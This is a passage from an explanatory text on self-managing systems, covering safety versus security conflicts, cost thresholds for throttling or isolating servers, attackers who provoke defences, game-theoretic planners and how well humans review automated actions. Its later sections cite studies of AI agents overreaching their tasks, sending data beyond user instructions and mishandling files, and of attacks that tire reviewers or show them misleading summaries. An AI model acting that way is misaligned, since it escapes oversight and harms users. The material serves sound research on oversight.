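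If the manager restarts a hospital pump to close a security hole, the patient stops receiving painkiller during the restart, but if it waits, an intruder might use the hole to change the dose. A limit that forbids stopping the pump would prevent that interruption but leave the hole open for longer.

Spare machines reduce the conflict. The shop can restart its ten web servers one at a time without going below nine, which takes 20 minutes if each restart takes two. If it first adds two servers with the new software, it can restart three at a time and finish in about ten minutes. This doesn't work for a single pump or a database without a second copy. Engineers have developed ways to update some software while it runs, keeping the new version in quarantine at first, but they have used them mainly on components that are not themselves critical to safety.

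Research on self-managing systems has paid little attention to such conflicts. In *A systematic review on security and safety of self-adaptive systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2023) reviewed 21 papers selected from more than 2,800 search results. They found that researchers did not model safety and security together, and often left the adaptation process out of their analysis of attacks and hazards. Most of the proposed methods had been tested only in simulations, often of simple cases.

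The review's *Codebook* (2022) lists the responses that the papers discuss. Some reduce or end the service, for example by restarting the system, sending a drone back to base or removing a component. Others block communication or switch to a spare sensor or controller. Any of these could improve safety in one situation and reduce it in another. For example, a drone that has blocked all communication can no longer receive a warning. The codebook records eight passages about monitoring but only one about verifying that an adaptation succeeded. These passages come from a small group of papers, so the counts are only a rough guide to what researchers have neglected.

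Other researchers have tried to address safety and security together. *MAPE-K/MAPE-SAC* describes a framework linking the control loop to security assurance cases, because security adaptations and the system's ordinary functions can interfere with each other. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents SAFT-GT, a set of modelling tools with the same general purpose. Better models can reveal a conflict earlier, but someone still has to decide which requirement takes priority.

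Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* recommends that every organisation decide in advance whether safety or security comes first by default in an unforeseen conflict. If safety comes first, operators might isolate the affected devices and rely on that to protect everything else. If security comes first, they rely on the separate safety system for protection and will probably have to accept an outage. A default rule is quick to apply, but it may be wrong for a particular machine, such as the pump.

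### Theft within every limit

Suppose an intruder controls one of the shop's web servers, which normally reads 100 customer records a minute. The intruder reads five more each minute and hides them in replies to ordinary web requests. At 7,200 records a day, copying all 200,000 customers' details takes four weeks.

None of the safeguards described so far would stop this. The shop keeps its six live servers, so the Simplex monitor does not act. The manager makes no change, so there is no plan to check or reverse and no change to rate-limit. An assurance case about page speed and cost would remain valid.

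Confidentiality is hard to add to the Simplex rule because once a record has been stolen from the shop, no simple controller can return the system to a safe state. The monitor would have to stop each improper disclosure before it happened, so it would have to distinguish the intruder's requests from the server's normal work.

The owner can still limit the total loss. If each server could read at most 1,000 records a day beyond those of logged-in customers, the theft would take 200 days instead of 28. If the servers could read only the records of logged-in customers, the intruder could not copy the whole list on demand, but would still see the details of everyone who logged in.

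## Responding while the cause is uncertain

Hard safety limits rule out the worst actions, but the shop's manager still has to choose among the permitted ones. Suppose a detector flags a web server and, as in Axelsson's installation, only about 2 per cent of such alarms are real. Isolating a healthy server would lose the shop sales for nothing, while leaving a compromised one connected would let the intruder carry on. The manager cannot eliminate both risks, but it can compare the average loss from each mistake.

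### When acting is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability of an attack, $F$ the cost of acting on a benign event and $M$ the loss that acting would prevent in an attack. Acting wastes $(1-p)F$ on average, while doing nothing forgoes $pM$. The manager should therefore act when $pM > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose an intruder on the server would cost the shop £200,000 if nobody intervened. Isolating the server stops the intruder but costs £10,000 in lost sales, whether or not there is an intruder. $F$ is then £10,000, and $M$ is £190,000 after subtracting the lost sales. The threshold is 10,000/200,000, or 5 per cent. If the probability of an intruder is 2 per cent, isolation is not justified, because on average it would save £3,800 and waste £9,800.

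The manager could instead throttle the server, limiting how many records it can read and how much data it can send. This costs £500 in slower pages and prevents £50,000 of the loss, so the threshold is 500/50,500, or about 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, throttling on average saves £1,000 and wastes £490, so the manager should throttle the server even though it is almost certainly healthy.

Passing its threshold makes a response better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still.

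| Probability of attack | Average gain from throttling | Average gain from isolating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −£248 | −£9,000 |
| 2% | £510 | −£6,000 |
| 6% | £2,530 | £2,000 |
| 10% | £4,550 | £10,000 |

Isolation becomes a better choice than throttling once the probability of a malicious cause exceeds about 6.4 per cent. This threshold depends on how much isolation costs that evening. If isolating a server at the peak of a sale cost £100,000, it would save only £100,000 net if the cause were malicious, and the threshold would be 50 per cent.

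The owner can estimate $F$ from sales records, but $M$ is largely a guess for a shop that has rarely suffered an attack. A rough guess may be enough. At 2 per cent, throttling is justified if $M$ is above £24,500, and isolation only if it exceeds £490,000.

Counting the same loss several times is a more serious mistake. Axelsson's detector raises about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. If all 20 true alarms come from one intrusion, throttling prevents £50,000 of damage once, while 1,000 needless throttlings cost £500,000. Each true alarm then prevents an average of only £2,500 of damage, and the threshold rises from 1 to 17 per cent. The manager should therefore group related alarms into incidents before applying the rule.

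### A ladder of responses

With these costs, the manager escalates through four responses. It gathers evidence at any probability of an intrusion, starts throttling at about 1 per cent and starts isolating at about 6.4 per cent. It restores the server from a clean copy last, because that requires some idea of what the intruder changed.

*Gathering evidence.* With perfect information, the manager would isolate the server only in the 2 per cent of cases where an attack is real, saving £3,800 on average across all cases. Throttling without further evidence gains £510, so an immediate, certain answer is worth up to £3,290. If each minute of delay during an attack reduces what isolation can save by £10,000, waiting costs £200 a minute on average, and the answer is worth waiting for only if it comes within about 16 minutes. Throttling the server in the meantime reduces the cost of waiting.

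Imperfect evidence can also change the decision. If the probability of an attack is 2 per cent, the odds are 1 to 49. A clue five times as common in attacks as in harmless events raises the odds to 5 to 49, or about 9 per cent, which is enough to justify isolating the server.

*Throttle and isolate.* Chess and colleagues recommend cutting the intruder off as far as possible once the system has identified roughly which parts the intruder has reached. The manager can sever outside connections, shut machines down or change the high-level policies that govern them. It should copy the disk and memory before it shuts down or rebuilds anything, since investigators may need the copies.

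For restoring a system, Chess and colleagues separate the parts that hold important changing data from the parts that don't. A web server holds no such data, so the manager can rebuild it from a known secure copy. But restoring the order database to yesterday's copy would delete today's orders. IBM's Secure Distributed Storage offered one way to avoid this loss, since it could rebuild a file from just over half of its servers. The other servers ignored a compromised one until somebody had reinitialised it, and a server returning after an outage retrieved from the others whatever it had missed. The system also periodically reshuffled the pieces of its files, which made any pieces an intruder had already taken useless.

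### Provoking the defence

An outsider who learns these thresholds can use the manager to harm the shop. If the initial probability of an attack is 2 per cent, evidence only 3.3 times as likely in an attack as in ordinary operation is enough to trigger isolation. An outsider who can produce such evidence at will can cost the shop £10,000 per false alarm without breaking in.

The owner might include the cost of future provocations in $F$. If one needless isolation would teach the outsider to provoke nine more, the mistake costs £100,000 in total and the threshold rises to about 34 per cent, but the higher threshold also makes the system less likely to isolate a real intruder.

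The outsider can also exploit the probability by forging alarms. Normally there are 49 harmless alarms for each real one. If the outsider adds 100 forged alarms to these 50, only one in 150 is real, or 0.7 per cent, which is below even the threshold for throttling. An owner who recalculates the probability will correctly stop responding to these alarms, and the outsider can then launch a real attack.

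The ladder limits this damage, because a provocation that leads only to throttling costs the shop £500. Before isolating a server, the manager could require evidence that outsiders cannot easily produce, such as a program on the server's disk that matches no signed release. Some real intrusions leave no such trace, so the manager would isolate the affected servers late or not at all.

### Disconnection that harms others

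Fink and Frincke describe a group of research organisations that share computing resources over a network. One organisation's policy is to disconnect whenever it detects worm-like activity. This protects its own machines but may cut off another organisation that depends on its services in real time. Fink and Frincke expect that verifying that a policy's harm to others is acceptably low will be difficult or impossible. They also ask whether an autonomic system that tried to avoid all such harm would be unable to decide anything.

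The threshold can be badly wrong when others bear part of the cost. Suppose the shop's payment company has an $F$ of £10,000 and an $M$ of £190,000 for disconnecting from its customers, so it would disconnect at 5 per cent. If 50 shops would each lose £5,000 in sales, the total cost of a false alarm is £260,000, and the threshold should be 58 per cent. Disconnection might also stop a worm from reaching those shops, which would increase $M$ and lower the threshold. The payment company cannot estimate either effect well without information from its customers.

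An attacker who wants to hurt the shops could therefore look for the supplier that disconnects most readily. The shops can reduce this risk by keeping a second payment company, or by agreeing in advance on a restricted connection that stays open during an alarm.

### Planning against an opponent

The threshold rule treats an attack as a chance event, whereas game theory models the attacker as an opponent who picks the most damaging move available. *A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into the planning step of the control loop.

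Their planner models each component of the system as a player. Healthy components try to maximise the system's utility, and compromised ones by default try to minimise it. Whether a suspect component is compromised is uncertain, so a neural network estimates the probability from sensor readings. This hidden information makes the game a Bayesian game. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own, and carries out the healthy components' choices.

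In one test, a simulated news site had three servers, two of them suspect, and a compromised server discarded every request it received. With no suspicion, the planner sent each server a third of the requests. When both suspect servers were certainly compromised, it sent 84 per cent to the healthy one, because sending more would have overloaded it. Averaged over combinations of compromise probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent, utility was about 15 per cent higher than with probabilistic model checking, an established planning method. The two methods did equally well without an attack, and the gain grew as compromise became more likely, so a system where the probability of compromise is usually 2 per cent should expect a much smaller gain.

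A second test, on routing data through a small network, shows that the planner roughly follows the threshold rule. The shortest route took two steps and passed through a suspect node, while the safe route took four. If the node was compromised, it would send the data back, making the journey six steps. Avoiding the node therefore wasted two steps if it was healthy and saved two if it was not, which gives a threshold of 2/(2 + 2), or 50 per cent. The planner switched to the safe route at about that point. Avoiding another suspect node wasted one step if it was healthy and saved two if it was not, which gives a threshold of one-third, and the planner switched at about 35 per cent.

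The third test concerned SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers use for security experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a simulator of the plant to calculate the consequences of different actions. When an attacker had forced a tank's outlet pump shut, the planner closed the inlet valve so that the tank would not overflow. When an attacker had reversed the water-level signal, the planner had the valve do the opposite of what the signal indicated. This works if the diagnosis is right, but reversing a healthy sensor's signal would cause the overflow that the response was meant to prevent.

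Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Each player acts only once, so the game does not cover an intruder who probes the defence for months. They assume the attacker is fully hostile, although a thief may prefer to keep the shop running. A game can also have many equilibria (one version of the water-tank game had 31), and the planner then needs another criterion to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the planner with other methods on the water plant.

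Computing time is another obstacle. Solving the game took 0.75 seconds with five components and 99 seconds with eight. The planner therefore solves many cases in advance and looks up the most similar one during an attack, which takes about two seconds in all. If a shop's manager kept adding servers, the planner would have to keep solving new games.

The game also takes the probability of compromise as given. An outsider can change that probability by forging evidence against a healthy server, and the model does not include this move. The planner is useful for deciding how the remaining servers should share the work, but it does not solve the problem of attackers deliberately triggering defences.

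### What a person adds

Before IBM built its antivirus immune system in the 1990s, people handled almost every step of the response to a new virus. A user or an antivirus program flagged something odd, somebody sent the suspect file to an antivirus company, and an expert analysed it and wrote instructions for detecting and removing the virus. Chess and colleagues report that the immune system automated every stage and that experts handled only the difficult cases, so a significant percentage of new viruses needed no human involvement. A hierarchy of intermediate computers stored earlier results, which kept suspicious files from overwhelming the analysis centre during large outbreaks.

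Administrators could also require confirmation before the system sent a file outside the company, or turn this requirement off if they trusted the analysis centre. They could answer the confirmation request without knowing anything about viruses, because they knew whether the company trusted the centre.

For the same reason, Pasquale and colleagues divide the questions in their smart home between the tenant and the engineer. They warn that an abrupt, unexplained request can reduce trust in the system.

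Amazon's Kiro team leaves more to people. According to Somarouthu, 96.9 per cent of its incident agent's tool calls only read information, and the team can place controls on the rest. When the evidence is ambiguous, models from three different providers assess it in parallel, and the agent gathers more evidence if they disagree. In the incident at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the engineer wrote only one sentence, choosing the next step. This vendor's account, published in August 2026, does not show how often engineers accept a wrong diagnosis.

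Palcuie (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, describes a similar division of labour in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about the company's incident response. Palcuie rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still confuses correlation with causation. Both accounts support having a person make the decision, provided they examine the evidence.

### How good are human approvals?

Independent experiments suggest that people often approve actions they should reject. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attached a file built from the raw invoices. The attachment's name and recipient both looked harmless.

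| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The benefit of the added sentence is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two rows could be anywhere from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in both conditions.

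These figures also show that approval provides little reassurance. If 2 per cent of all requests are unsafe, 1.2 per cent of those approved by reviewers given the short description are still unsafe. The share falls to 0.6 per cent when reviewers are told the consequence in one sentence. Reviewers in real work might do worse, since they see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did and have less reason to stay alert.

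Asking people to set rules in advance does not necessarily improve protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements among 113 people without software backgrounds. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on a model's review, and the rest wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The share of these seven that was blocked was 20 percentage points lower with standing rules than with individual approval, and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked.

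Many users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

### Alarm fatigue

Security staff face the same problem on a larger scale. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security operations centre (a team that reviews a company's alerts) that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent corresponded to true attacks, far below even the shop's threshold for throttling. Another 49 per cent were accurate detections of activity with a legitimate business reason. Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic) likewise attributed most false alarms to real but legitimate behaviour.

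When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, analysts often add an exclusion, such as "ignore this backup program". Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Among those based on a file's path or name, 64 per cent would let through any ordinary program that used the right file name. Each exclusion may have been reasonable when somebody added it, but as exclusions accumulate, they give intruders more ways to avoid detection.

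Ranking alerts is an alternative to silencing them. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, how irregularly it occurred, and the number and variety of alerts around it. Analysts can then start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time. Across eight datasets, a real alert ranked above a false one 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72 per cent when alerts were ranked by severity alone. Most of the datasets came from test networks. In a self-managing shop, a new software release might cause many rare and varied alerts at once and push a real attack down the list.

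Even careful analysts may not know what caused an alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from their own workplace. The analysts judged correctly whether an alarm was real 83 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent of their explanations matched the actual cause. The study is small, but the difference matters for the choice of response, because knowing that an alarm is real is enough to isolate a server, while a lasting repair depends on knowing the cause.

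### Which decisions should wait for a person?

One common approach sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This reduces how many requests the person has to review, but the sorting has to be accurate, and attackers may target the person instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that tire out reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

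For the shop, speed matters as well as reversibility. If an engineer takes half an hour to answer and an intruder does £10,000 of damage a minute, waiting for approval to isolate the server would lose the whole £190,000 that isolation could have saved. Once the probability passes the threshold, the manager should throttle or isolate a single server without waiting for approval, and the engineer can then decide whether to keep it offline. The manager should get approval before it restores the database, because customers would lose orders, or disconnects the payment company, because customers would be unable to pay.

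The request should include the supporting evidence and state the consequence, for example that restoring the database will delete the 340 orders placed since six o'clock. It should also include the question the engineer is best placed to answer, such as whether the new release is supposed to contact a machine abroad. If nobody replies, the server can stay isolated, but the manager should leave the database as it is.
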